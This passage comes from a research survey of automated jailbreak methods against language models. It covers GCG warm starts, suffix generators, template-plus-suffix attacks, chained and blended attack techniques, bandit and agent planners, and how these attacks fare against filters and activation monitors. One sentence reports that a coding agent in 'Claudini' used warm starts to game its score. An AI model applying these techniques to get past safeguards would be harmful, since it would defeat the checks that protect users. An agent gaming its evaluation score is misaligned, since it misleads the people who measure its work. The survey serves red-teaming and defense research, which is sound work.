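Choosing the starting suffix with the lowest initial loss is sensible, but it doesn't always give the best start. In the two-token example above, AA has a lower loss than AB but is the worse place to start. The loss also measures only how likely the model is to begin by agreeing. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ECHO* that attacks shouldn't optimize for this, because a model can agree and then give an evasive answer. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded on 30% of AdvBench requests, while their own search, which scores the full reply for harmfulness, reached 66% with its single best prompt. The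 two attacks differ in other ways too, but a starting suffix chosen for an agreeable opening could well lead to evasive answers as well.

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) offers a related explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. Strong suffixes dominate attention just before the reply begins, which weakens the model's representation of the request. Searches that start from existing suffixes already have much of this effect.

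Neither explanation implies that every attack can help every other. LeVi and colleagues define the compliance direction separately for each attack, and they use the same attack to produce the starting points and to continue from them. Their work therefore doesn't establish whether a role-play prompt from PAIR would push a model in a direction that helps GCG.

### Training a generator on search results

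A learned generator takes the idea of reuse further. Instead of storing a few good suffixes, it learns from thousands of them and writes new ones to suit each request. Liao and Sun built AmpleGCG in four steps:

1. They ran GCG on 445 AdvBench requests and kept every candidate suffix.
2. They sent these candidates to the target and used two automatic judges to discard the failures. This left 318 requests with suffixes that worked on both Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B.
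3. They fine-tuned a Llama-2-7B model on pairs of requests and successful suffixes, so that it learned to write a suffix when given a request.
4. For each new request, they had the generator write many suffixes, using a sampling method that penalizes similar outputs, and counted the request as broken if any suffix worked.

They tested the generator on 100 requests that it had not trained on, with Llama-2-7B as the target:

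| Method | Suffixes tried per request | ASR | Time for all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate search for each request | 1 | 1% | 122 hours |
| GCG, separate search, all candidates | 192,000 | 16% | 122 hours |
| GCG, one search for a shared suffix | 1 | 39% | 6 hours |
| GCG, shared search, best suffix from each step | 257 | 94% | 6 hours |
| AmpleGCG | 200 | 99% | 6 minutes |

The first two rows make GCG look worse than it is. Liao and Sun chose 56 of the 100 test requests because separate GCG searches had already failed on them, so those searches could have succeeded on at most 44%. The shared search is a fairer comparison, and it came within five points of AmpleGCG.

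With 100 suffixes per request, AmpleGCG broke 96% of the 56 hard requests, although the searches that supplied its training data had broken none of them. The generator had evidently learned something from the easier requests that carried over to these. None of its suffixes were among the 192,000 that GCG had tried for each request, so it wasn't just repeating what the search had found.

*AmpleGCG-Plus* (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024) improved the training. Pretraining helped a lot, even though the suffixes are gibberish. With 100 suffixes per request, a generator that started from a pretrained language model reached 93%, while one that started from random weights reached 78%. Training on all the successful suffixes, about 100 times as many as before, raised the 93% result to 96%. Filtering the training data with a stricter judge raised it to 99%, even though this removed almost 1.6 million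 examples.

Under stricter scoring, which required two judges to agree that a reply was harmful, AmpleGCG's success rate with 200 suffixes fell from 99% to 90%. AmpleGCG-Plus reached 95%. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of requests with different wording and topics, AmpleGCG-Plus raised the success rate with 100 suffixes from 79% to 96%.

Both teams also trained generators on suffixes optimized against four open models, Vicuna and Guanaco in two sizes each, and sent the output to OpenAI's closed models. Kumar and colleagues kept only suffixes that had broken all four. These are the results on 50 requests, with 200 suffixes each:

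| Target | AmpleGCG | AmpleGCG-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 18% |

Adding an agreeing phrase after the suffix raised AmpleGCG-Plus's success rate on GPT-4 to 22%, but it made no difference or slightly reduced success in several other cases. The two generators differed by a single request on GPT-4o. All four targets are now old, so the table mainly shows how unevenly the learned suffixes carried over, even among models from one company.

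### The loop between search and generator

Search results can train a generator, which can then suggest better starting points for the next search. The results of that search can go back into training, and the cycle can repeat.

AdvPrompter, the generator of readable suffixes from Paulus and colleagues, learns through a loop like this. Di, He and colleagues, in *ProAdvPrompter*, a later version of the same idea, describe the search half of their loop. The generator proposes possible next tokens for a suffix, and the search keeps whichever one makes the target most likely to give the desired reply $y$:

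$$q_l = \arg\max_{q \in C_l}\ p_{\text{target}}\left(y \mid x, q_{<l}, q\right)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $q_{<l}$ is the suffix so far, and $C_l$ is the set of tokens that the generator proposes for position $l$. The search then moves to the next position. Fine-tuning the generator on the finished suffixes changes which tokens it proposes next time, so each round of search benefits from earlier rounds. However, the generator guides the search at every token instead of supplying a complete starting suffix.

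This search takes many queries to the target, because choosing each token requires several. Di and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which collects suffixes that have already worked and trains on them again, with more weight on hard cases. They report about twice AdvPrompter's success rate and roughly 20% less training time.

AdvPrompter left plenty of room for improvement. Jia and colleagues list its published success rates as 64% on Vicuna-7B, 74% on Mistral-7B and 24% on Llama-2-7B. When Kumar and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it succeeded on 4% of requests. Di and colleagues found that many of its suffixes were harmless text that had no effect on the target. Its suffixes are more readable than AmpleGCG's but work less often.

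There is strong evidence that search can train a good generator, but much weaker evidence that a generator can improve a later search. None of the results above directly measures whether a generated suffix speeds up GCG. Liao and Sun sent the generated suffixes straight to the target without optimizing them further, as did Kumar and colleagues. In ProAdvPrompter, the savings come from the whole training procedure, so we can't tell how much the generator's proposals helped the search.

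A direct test would need at least three groups with the same total computation. One would run GCG from a neutral string, another would run it from a generated suffix, and the third would skip GCG and use the computation to generate more suffixes. The third group matters because AmpleGCG improved from 83% with 50 suffixes to 99% with 200, with almost no extra computation. If generating more suffixes works that well, a GCG search may add little, except on targets where the generator fails.

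### Chaining attacks on images

Researchers studying image classifiers have built longer chains of warm starts. Composite Adversarial Attack, which Mao and colleagues published in 2021, runs several attacks in series, and each attack after the first starts from the altered image the previous one produced. In an ensemble, every attack starts from the original image instead.

Each attack in the chain adds changes, so the total can exceed the limit ε, and the method then has to clip or shrink the changes before it continues. Order also matters, because an attack may work well after one attack and badly after a different one. Mao and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for good sequences, treating high success and few steps as separate goals. Liu and colleagues, who developed a rival method called AutoAE, point out that this leaves the user with a set of possible sequences and no clear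 rule for choosing among them. In their comparison, AutoAE built a stronger ensemble with less computation, although they were testing their own method.

Diminishing returns also don't carry over to chains. The proof for ensembles assumes each attack has a fixed result on each image, whatever else the tester runs. In a chain, an attack that fails from the original image may succeed from the altered one, so it can add more after another attack than it would achieve alone. It can also add less if the earlier attack leaves it with an image from which it can't succeed.

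Attacks are easier to chain against image models than against language models. Every image attack takes an image and returns an image, so any attack can start from another's output. GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN each work on a different kind of text, so one attack's output has to be converted before another can use it, and the gibberish GCG produces may be of little use to a method that rewrites prose.

### Narrow searches and hidden costs

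A warm start saves time by directing the search toward places where earlier attacks succeeded, but it can also keep the search away from everywhere else. The clearest example is self-transfer's 12% success rate on R2D2. The attack that succeeded needed a different kind of prompt, which no suffix search would have found.

AmpleGCG's suffixes differed from one another by about 70 edits on average, compared with 51 for the shared GCG search, but suffixes that look different can still rely on the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues tested AmpleGCG-Plus against circuit breakers, a defense that trains a model to reroute its internal representations of harmful content. The generator produced 200 suffixes for each of 100 requests, and all of them failed.

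They then tried all 520 requests in AdvBench and succeeded on 10. Those 10 presumably came from the 420 requests outside the test set, most of which the generator had seen in training. Of the 65 suffixes that worked, 22 were already in the training data.

The compliance directions suggest one reason for such failures. If good starting points all push a model in a similar direction, a defense that blocks movement in that direction could stop them all. A tester who used only warm starts might then conclude that the defense is strong when it is strong against only one kind of attack. Testers can reduce this risk by also running some searches from neutral strings or using attacks of a different kind.

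Warm starts are still useful against a new defense if the tester keeps searching. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) broke one defended model by starting from a suffix that had worked without the defense.

The cost of finding the starting point is easy to leave out. If it takes $S$ steps to find, and the average search takes $c$ steps from a cold start and $w$ from a warm one, then the warm start saves computation over $n$ behaviors only if

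$$S + nw < nc, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{S}{c-w}$$

In the averages from Jia and colleagues, $c$ is 510 and $w$ is 64. A starting suffix that took 1,000 steps to find would therefore reduce the total number of steps by the third behavior, but it would about double the total for a single behavior. $S$ should also include the steps spent on starting points that the tester tried and rejected. Leaving out the steps in $S$ creates a loophole, and in *Claudini* a coding agent used warm starts to game its score.

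A learned generator takes much more compute to build. AmpleGCG's six minutes cover only writing suffixes for the test requests. Separate GCG searches on those requests took about 1.2 hours each on one high-end chip. At that rate, producing AmpleGCG's training data, which required searches on 445 requests, would have taken around 540 hours, before any training. The shared GCG search took six hours and reached 94%, and its 257 suffixes could also be reused on new requests. A red team with one model to test would probably do better with the shared search. The generator makes more sense for a team that expects to need suffixes for thousands of requests, or that can download a generator already trained by someone else.

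## Why can two methods in one prompt succeed where each alone fails?

To get a harmful answer, an attack usually has to make the model start its reply without refusing, and then keep it from refusing partway through or changing the subject. GCG and random search work directly on only the first of these.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, express this as a formula. Let $A$ be the event that the reply opens compliantly, and $B$ the event that it opens with a refusal. The chance of success is

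$$P(\text{success}) = P(A)\,P(\text{success}\mid A) + P(B)\,P(\text{success}\mid B)$$

The second term is small, because a model that starts by refusing rarely goes on to help. The first term is a product, so it is small if either factor is small. Suffix search raises $P(A)$. Rewriting the text around the request, which Wang and colleagues call the template, mainly raises $P(\text{success}\mid A)$. With hypothetical numbers, and ignoring the second term:

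| Attack | Opens compliantly | Delivers after that | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix only | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Template only | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Both in one prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Running the first two attacks separately could break at most 36% of behaviors, even if they never succeeded on the same one. The joint attack breaks 81%, assuming that neither method lowers the probability the other raises. If the suffix garbles the prompt so badly that the chance of delivering falls back to 0.2, the joint attack succeeds only 18% of the time.

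Wang and colleagues measured both factors. On Llama-2-7B, a refined template raised the share of agreeable openings that led to a successful attack from 70% to 88%. The template also made the opening itself more likely. On Llama-2-70B, it raised the initial log probability of the desired first word from about −12 to −10, or from roughly one in 160,000 to one in 22,000. That is a sevenfold improvement, but nearly all of the increase needed must still come from the suffix.

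### Alternating between template and suffix

TASO, short for Template and Suffix Optimization, starts from a template adapted from the hand-written one that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. It then repeats four steps:

1. Keep the template fixed and search for a suffix that makes an agreeing first word more likely.
2. Send the combined prompt to the target, and stop if a judge model scores the reply as a success.
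3. Otherwise, sample several replies and have an attacker model describe how they fell short.
4. Add instructions to the template that rule out those failures, then search for a new suffix.

The step limit for the suffix search grows by 1,000 each round, for up to ten rounds. The attacker model only has to summarize and rephrase, so a small one is enough. On Llama-3-8B, TASO reached 94% with Qwen-7B in this role and 88% with GPT-4 Turbo.

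On 50 HarmBench requests, TASO succeeded 88% of the time against Llama-2-7B, and a run with 200 requests gave almost the same result. GCG, the best of 17 earlier attacks against that model, had a published rate of 43.9%. Averaged over 12 open models, TASO succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the strongest baseline, AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of jailbreak strategies.

The comparison between TASO and earlier attacks is loose. Wang and colleagues took the baseline figures from two other papers, and AutoDAN-Turbo's average covers only ten of the 12 models. TASO averages 90.6% on those ten. On three of the 12 models, at least one single attack beat TASO. The budgets also differ, since TASO can take up to 55,000 suffix steps with one query each, while the usual GCG run makes 256,000 evaluations. TASO also has a newer optimizer and a 50-token suffix instead of a 20-token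 one.

Wang and colleagues' own ablation, in which they removed one half of the method at a time, is more informative:

| Target | Template refinement only | Suffix search only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 70% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 82% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88% | 78% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 86% | 78% | 90% |

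The results on Llama-3-8B are the strongest evidence for combining attacks. Running the template and suffix attacks separately would have broken only 10% of the behaviors, while TASO, which combines them, broke 88%. Extra computation can't explain the difference, because TASO averaged 5,400 queries per behavior and the suffix-only search averaged about 47,800. The 0% success rates in the template column are less conclusive, since those runs made only 45 queries per behavior.

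On most of the other models, one half did nearly as well as the whole. On Llama-3.1-70B, suffix search alone did better.

The suffix-only version also kept TASO's starting template, so it was already a joint attack. On Llama-2-7B, it beat GCG's published success rate by 26 points, and alternating added another 18. So more than half of TASO's lead over GCG on that model came from something other than the alternation, such as the starting template or the newer optimizer.

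### Joining two finished attacks

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler combination, letting an existing method finish its prompt and then searching for a suffix to append. With PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and a persuasion-based method called PAP, it reached 26% to 36% on Llama-2-7B. All four combinations did worse than GCG's published result without a template.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fixed order, since the first method can't revise its prompt when the suffix search fails. But the suffix-only version of TASO also had a fixed template and reached 70%. The choice of template seems to matter at least as much as the alternation.

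The TAP combination was allowed 50,000 queries per behavior but used only about 2,600 on average, even though it failed on 64% of behaviors. Most of the failed searches must have stopped early, presumably because a judge accepted replies that the final evaluator rejected. This would happen if the prompts had drifted from the original request, and a suffix can't correct that drift.

Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues (*Advancing Jailbreak Strategies*, 2025) noticed this drift in PAIR and hoped adding GCG would correct it. In each round of their hybrid, GCG finds a new adversarial string, software attaches it to PAIR's latest draft, and PAIR uses the target's reply to write the next draft. To save time, they optimized a single token instead of a full suffix. They tested the hybrid on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, with two judges. Llama Guard missed many harmful replies, while a judge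 model built for SorryBench caught more of them.

| Target | PAIR (Llama Guard) | Hybrid (Llama Guard) | PAIR (SorryBench judge) | Hybrid (SorryBench judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 44.0% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.4% | 24.0% | 31.4% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.0% | 79.0% | 58.4% | 91.6% |

On Llama-2-7B, the hybrid beat PAIR according to one judge and lost to it according to the other. The hybrid used Llama Guard to decide when to stop, so it may have found prompts that Llama Guard in particular would score as successful. The PAIR results came from prompts that another team had already generated, and Ahmed and colleagues give no results for GCG alone. The large gains on Vicuna and Llama-3 are promising, but they don't establish that the hybrid beats both of the methods it combines.

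EnJa, an earlier hybrid attack, depended heavily on how its parts were connected. In *EnJa*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Vicuna-13B to disguise the request, added a GCG suffix and wrote a passage to connect the two. On Llama-2-7B, EnJa succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 64% for GCG alone. Without the connecting passage, EnJa's success rate fell to 44%, lower than GCG's.

EnJa's suffix search also differed from ordinary GCG in using a warm start and a loss that penalized refusals after an agreeable opening. With that loss, a suffix can act on both factors in TASO's formula, so the two methods don't always handle one factor each.

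### Blending prompts from several attacks

A joint attack can also work without a suffix. *LASH* (Nafi, Suya and colleagues, 2026) ran PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo for at most 20 queries in total, then had a language model blend their prompts into one. A genetic algorithm used the target's replies to adjust each prompt's influence on the blend.

Nafi and colleagues capped LASH and the query-based baselines at 160 queries per request. Across six targets and 100 requests, LASH averaged 74.5%, compared with 40.7% for TAP, the best single attack. On one target, GPT-5.4-nano, which is newer than most models in this literature, LASH reached 31% and TAP 24%.

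LASH also beat an ensemble of its ingredients, the original prompts, on all six targets, with 80% against 49% on Llama-2-7B. This is the right kind of comparison because it separates the effect of blending prompts from the effect of having several to choose from. But the ingredients had only 20 queries, and LASH had up to 140 more.

The baseline results also look odd. On Llama-2-7B, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo broke 1%, 31% and 7% of requests with the full 160 queries each. Together they could have broken at most 39%, yet their 20-query versions broke 49%. Nafi and colleagues may have underestimated the full attacks, which would make LASH's lead look larger than it is.

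### Chaining attacks like functions

People who write jailbreaks by hand often mix techniques. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, a 2025 analysis of human jailbreak attempts, most conversations involved more than one. To automate this, researchers can treat each technique as a function that takes in text and returns altered text. They can then feed the output of one function into the next:

$$p(x) = f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$$

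In *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) built a small programming language for such chains. A language model proposed new chains after seeing earlier ones, and an automatic judge scored each chain on five requests. Across 10,460 chains, the average success rate generally rose with the number of steps. In their tests, the best chains beat the best existing attacks by 10 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and 50 on GPT-4o.

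That trend doesn't mean that adding a step usually helps, because the search kept chains with above-average scores and used them as examples for new ones. Many of the longer chains may therefore have descended from successful shorter ones. The results also depended on which techniques the search could use. With its full library, it produced 20 chains that averaged over 80% on GPT-4o within ten rounds, but with only two generic functions, its top 20 averaged less than 70% even after 80 rounds.

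Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, chained simpler functions, such as ciphers and reversed spelling. Each one is reversible, so software can decode the target's answer by undoing the steps in the opposite order:

$$p^{-1}(y) = f_1^{-1}(f_2^{-1}(f_3^{-1}(y)))$$

With 20 functions and no repeats, there are 380 ordered chains of two and 6,840 of three, although some make no sense.

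Huang drew 25 random chains for each of 320 HarmBench requests and counted a request as broken if any chain worked. The chains broke 84% to 91% of requests across five Claude and GPT-4o models from 2024. Running the 20 functions separately did about as well, and a single random chain did poorly. A chain was therefore no stronger than its parts on average. Chaining helped because it supplied thousands of new attacks. If every attempt had the same independent 8% chance of success, 25 attempts would break 88% of requests.

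### When joining hurts

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested every ordered pair of 12 simple techniques, such as translation, role-play and fictional framing, without searching for good combinations. They applied each pair to 520 AdvBench requests and targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. They counted a pair as a success only if both techniques were still present in the final prompt and the pair beat each technique alone.

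Between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs met this standard, depending on the target, and no pair improved on both techniques for all three models. Even these figures may be too high. Bugnot and colleagues counted any improvement, however small, so some pairs could have passed by chance. They also scored each pair only on prompts where both techniques survived, but scored the single techniques on all 520 prompts.

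These results fit with the upward trend in h4rm3l. Most combinations fail, and a search can discard the failures and build on the rest.

A tester who compares a pair of techniques only with the weaker one can mistake a useless combination for an improvement. Fictional framing was by far the strongest single technique, with success rates of 47% to 70%. Adding it after a weaker technique often raised that technique's success rate, but the pair usually did worse than fictional framing alone.

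Many of the failures came from the order in which the techniques were applied. When the first technique scrambled or encoded the text, the model applying the second often failed to identify what it was supposed to rewrite, and one of the techniques was missing from the result. Techniques that changed the argument but not the format were easier to combine.

Two methods can also both remain intact in one prompt but push the target toward different responses. Ahmed and colleagues combined GCG with WordGame, which replaces sensitive words with a guessing game. GCG pushes the target to begin its reply by agreeing to the request, but targets tended to begin by working through the game. Adding GCG changed WordGame's success rate by less than two percentage points on every model, with both judges.

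Sometimes the combined prompt is too hard for the model to follow. GPT-4 had this problem with the three suffixes that Zou and colleagues joined together. A model may also comply but give a muddled answer.

Filters add another factor to the formula, the chance that both the prompt and the reply get through. Suppose a readable template succeeds 18% of the time and always passes the filter. Adding a suffix raises its success rate to 81% without the filter, but only 20% of those attacks pass the filter. The joint attack then succeeds about 16% of the time, less often than the template alone.

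Against a perplexity filter set at a threshold from earlier work, TASO had a success rate of 88%, while GCG's was zero. The readable template probably lowered the average perplexity of the whole prompt enough to hide the suffix. A filter that scored short stretches of text separately would be harder to fool this way.

When Llama Guard checked both prompts and replies, LASH's average success rate fell from 74.5% to 18.0%, slightly below AutoDAN-Turbo's 18.5%. LASH didn't optimize against the filter. The complete harmful answers that made it successful on undefended models may also have made it easier to block, since a filter recognizes them more easily than vague ones.

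A hybrid attack can also get past a defense that stops both of its parts. Ahmed and colleagues tested their hybrids against JBShield, which monitors the model's activations, and Gradient Cuff, which checks how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly. On Vicuna-7B, the hybrid of GCG and PAIR succeeded 37% of the time against JBShield and 58% against Gradient Cuff, while PAIR alone almost never succeeded against either. Both defenses blocked every attack on Llama-2 and Llama-3.

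The most surprising result was for GCG with WordGame. Gradient Cuff blocked WordGame completely on Vicuna-7B, but the combination succeeded 57% of the time. Without the defense, adding GCG had made almost no difference. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the game makes the model less likely to refuse at the start, but that should have helped WordGame alone too. If the result holds up, testers can't use an undefended model to decide which combinations are worth trying against a defended one.

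## How are combinations chosen, and can AI agents invent them?

$K$ techniques can form $K^n$ ordered chains of $n$ steps if a technique can appear more than once. The 12 simple techniques that Bugnot and colleagues tested in pairs would make 1,728 chains of three and 20,736 chains of four. Trying every four-step chain once on each of HarmBench's 400 requests would take about 8.3 million queries, and most of them would go to combinations that don't work. An attacker limited to a few dozen queries per request needs a way to pick promising chains.

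### Learning what works after a failure

Qi, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *MAJIC*, reduced the problem to a square table. Their pool contains five kinds of disguise for a harmful request: an imagined setting, obscured wording, professional role-play, a literary form, and a reversal that turns the request into its opposite. Each entry in the table records how often disguise $j$ succeeded after disguise $i$ had failed:

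$$A_{ij} = \frac{N_{\text{succeed}}(j \mid i)}{N_{\text{fail}}(i)}$$

Filling in the table takes many attempts, so Qi and colleagues ran them on a stand-in model, Llama-3-8B, with 50 requests. They sent none of these queries to the real target.

The table has only $K^2$ entries, however long the chains get. This saving depends on the Markov assumption that the best next step depends only on the current one. The table cannot represent a combination that works only after two particular disguises have already changed the prompt.

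A softmax function then turns each row into probabilities:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{\exp(A_{ij}/T)}{\sum_{k}\exp(A_{ik}/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the attack favors the best entry. In a hypothetical row, role-play has failed on 40 requests, and three other disguises then succeeded on 4, 12 and 20 of them:

| Next disguise | Success after role-play failed | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
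|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured wording | 10% | 27% | 9% |
| Reversal | 30% | 33% | 24% |
| Literary form | 50% | 40% | 67% |

At a temperature of 1, the choice is close to random. At 0.2, the attack usually picks the literary form but still tries the others, which is useful because the target may not behave like the stand-in.

The attack also adjusts the table as results come in from the target:

$$M_{ij} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,M_{ij} + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{k} M_{jk}\right)$$

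Here $r$ is the reward for the latest attempt and $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The term with $\gamma$ gives a disguise credit for leading to a promising next step. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure 0, $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the largest entry in the row of the disguise just tried is 0.6. If the literary form fails, its entry drops from 0.67 to 0.63. With the same settings, a failure by obscured wording would raise its entry from 0.09 to 0.11, because the credit for the next step outweighs the missing reward. Qi and colleagues also occasionally move the whole table slightly toward equal probabilities to keep the attack from settling too early.

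On HarmBench, MAJIC succeeded on 95.7% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 84.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of six baselines. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MAJIC succeeded on 41.2%, while no baseline exceeded 3.7%. Both models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Query limits don't seem to explain MAJIC's lead, because it needed a limit of only 40 queries for its GPT-4o result. The baselines apparently had a limit of 80, since the one that never succeeded on Claude averaged exactly 80 queries.

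Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using GPT-4o as the target:

| How MAJIC chose its disguises | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.2% | 33.4 |
| In a fixed order | 68.5% | 31.6 |
| Equal probabilities at first, then updates | 70.3% | 26.5 |
| Learned table, no updates | 76.5% | 20.2 |
| Learned table and updates | 95.7% | 13.1 |

Choosing disguises at random lowered MAJIC's success rate by 30 points, but the attack still beat five of the six baselines, so the disguises themselves account for much of its success. The updates added 19 points when the attack started from the learned table but only about five when it started from equal probabilities. A few dozen queries evidently improve the attack little unless it starts with a rough estimate of what works.

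### Choosing among 70 jailbreaks

An attacker may also have a large collection of finished jailbreaks and want to know which to use on a given model. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each jailbreak is a machine, and each query is a pull that scores 1 if the judge counts it as a success. The attacker has to divide the queries between learning how well each jailbreak works and using the best one found so far.

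One of their strongest algorithms was Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each jailbreak, which narrows as results arrive. For every new request, it draws one rate at random from each range and uses the jailbreak with the highest draw. For a jailbreak with 40 successes in 50 tries, the draw will nearly always be near 80%. For one with a single success in two tries, the draw might be 20% or 90%, so that jailbreak gets more chances until its real rate is clear.

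Shukla and colleagues tested 70 jailbreaks on 15 open models and used an algorithm called Thompson sampling to choose which jailbreak to try. The algorithm learned from one query for each of 9,036 requests, whereas trying every jailbreak on every request would have taken 632,520 queries. On separate test requests, it succeeded about 37 percentage points more often than picking jailbreaks at random.

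The extra queries would have helped very little. In one experiment, the training and test requests covered different subjects, such as finance and healthcare. Thompson sampling averaged 84.6%, and an algorithm that saw the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every training request averaged 86.2%.

Much of the gain came from learning which jailbreaks worked on each model. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, one of the strongest jailbreaks overall succeeded only 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 49%. Trying to match jailbreaks to individual requests worked less well. Three algorithms that used a numerical summary of each request averaged between 47% and 70% in the experiment with different subjects. Shukla and colleagues aren't sure why, but the result casts doubt on whether a planner gains much by tailoring its choice to each request.

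A tester may not need a bandit algorithm at all. With the same 9,036 queries, a tester could run all 70 jailbreaks on 129 requests and keep the one that succeeds most often. Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could mislead this method. They found an order in which it chose a jailbreak that later succeeded only 5.1% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2%. But they searched for that order, and a tester can shuffle the requests first. The standard error of each measured success rate would then be about four percentage points, so a jailbreak that succeeds 5% of the time would have almost no chance of being chosen.

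Bandits also optimize for the wrong goal when building an ensemble. They reward each jailbreak for its own successes, so they learn to favor those with the highest individual rates. In the earlier ten-behavior example, A and C made the best pair even though A and B had the highest rates. To cover more behaviors, a tester would have to reward each attack only for succeeding on behaviors the others missed, as AutoAE does. Even so, using several jailbreaks per request helped a lot here, and the average success rate reached 97% with five.

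Choosing jailbreaks well can't make up for a pool of weak ones. When Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 best jailbreaks, several bandit algorithms succeeded about 50% of the time. That was much better than random choice, at 20%, but only slightly better than sending the requests unaltered, at 44%.

### Agents with a toolbox

Language models can make these choices too. In *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one agent adds new attacks by searching for recent jailbreaking papers, turning the promising methods into code and trying them on a small set of requests. Another agent picks attacks for each test case, using a memory of how often each attack and combination has succeeded and how many queries it took.

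On HarmBench, AutoRedTeamer reached 82% on Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 67% for AutoDAN-Turbo. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo did better, with 76% to AutoRedTeamer's 69%. Preparing AutoRedTeamer took 82 queries, while preparing AutoDAN-Turbo took about 60,000.

A new attack joins the library only if it succeeds on at least 30% of the trial requests; otherwise the agent tries to improve it. The threshold applies to each attack's success on its own, so attack C from the ten-behavior example would fail to meet it.

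In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) attack coding assistants that write and run programs. An attempt succeeds only if the program does the intended harm inside an isolated test environment, so persuading the assistant to agree isn't enough. The attacker is a language model that can call several attack tools, reword the prompt without them and see why each attempt failed. Before each task, it also receives its three most relevant past successes, ranked by similarity with a small penalty for length.

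These are the results on 810 test cases against an assistant called OpenCodeInterpreter:

| Attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 55.5% |
| GCG | 54.7% |
| AdvPrompter | 46.4% |
| AmpleGCG | 41.1% |
| AutoDAN | 29.3% |
| RedCodeAgent with GCG only | 65.7% |
| RedCodeAgent with two tools | 70.3% |
| RedCodeAgent with five tools | 72.5% |
| RedCodeAgent with eight tools | 69.0% |

None of the four standard attacks beat the plain request. RedCodeAgent gained 11 points over GCG even when GCG was its only tool, so most of its lead can't have come from choosing among tools. Feedback, rewording and extra attempts must have helped. Extra attempts alone weren't enough, since GCG with up to three tries reached only 59.1%.

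Going from five tools to eight lowered the success rate. This can't happen in an ensemble, because it runs every attack. A planner has a limited number of steps, so a weak tool can use up steps that a better one could have used.

Guo and colleagues also compared RedCodeAgent with running all five baselines in sequence, and report that RedCodeAgent had a higher success rate and was more efficient. RedCodeAgent broke 587 cases, including 82 that no baseline broke, so the baselines together must have broken at least 505, or 62% of all cases. If both comparisons used the same baselines, RedCodeAgent's lead over the sequence was at most ten percentage points, much smaller than its lead over any single baseline.

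Some of the new successes were joint attacks. In one case, a GCG suffix failed on its own but worked once the agent also replaced a blocked command with an equivalent one.

### When the tools make things worse

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RedEvoAgent*, repeated several of these comparisons on newer targets. They placed models such as MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash inside Claude Code and Codex, two products that let a model edit files and run commands. Their attacker agent follows a short written guide to its tools, which the system develops in four steps:

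1. Run each tool alone on a set of training cases and rank the results.
2. Let the attacker agent work on the same cases, and credit each success to the tool it used last.
3. Have a stronger language model revise the guide using these records.
4. Test the new guide on separate validation cases, and keep it only if it beats the old one.

Steps 2 to 4 can repeat for up to four rounds. Crediting only the last tool prevents tools from getting credit just because the agent uses them often. But a joint attack may depend on a change that an earlier tool made, and that tool gets no credit.

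The table shows results in Claude Code on two test sets. The Agent Security Bench figures are success rates, and the AgentHarm figures are average harm scores out of 100.

| Attack | Agent Security Bench, MiniMax-M2.5 | AgentHarm, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 47.7 |
| GCG | 63.6 | 37.2 |
| AmpleGCG | 61.8 | 34.8 |
| Fixed templates | 40.4 | 28.5 |
| Role-play | 68.2 | 43.8 |
| FlipAttack | 91.8 | 67.9 |
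| RedCodeAgent | 76.4 | 37.5 |
| MAJIC | 74.2 | 45.5 |
| RedEvoAgent | 93.2 | 74.3 |

Both suffix tools did worse than no attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the suffixes look suspicious and provoke refusals, but refusals can't explain the whole drop. On MiniMax, the tools raised the refusal rate by less than three points while lowering the success rate by 9 and 11 points. The suffixes probably also confused the model about its task. GCG may do better when it can optimize on the target itself. Here it optimized on Qwen2.5-7B instead, because Zhang and colleagues treated the targets as black boxes.

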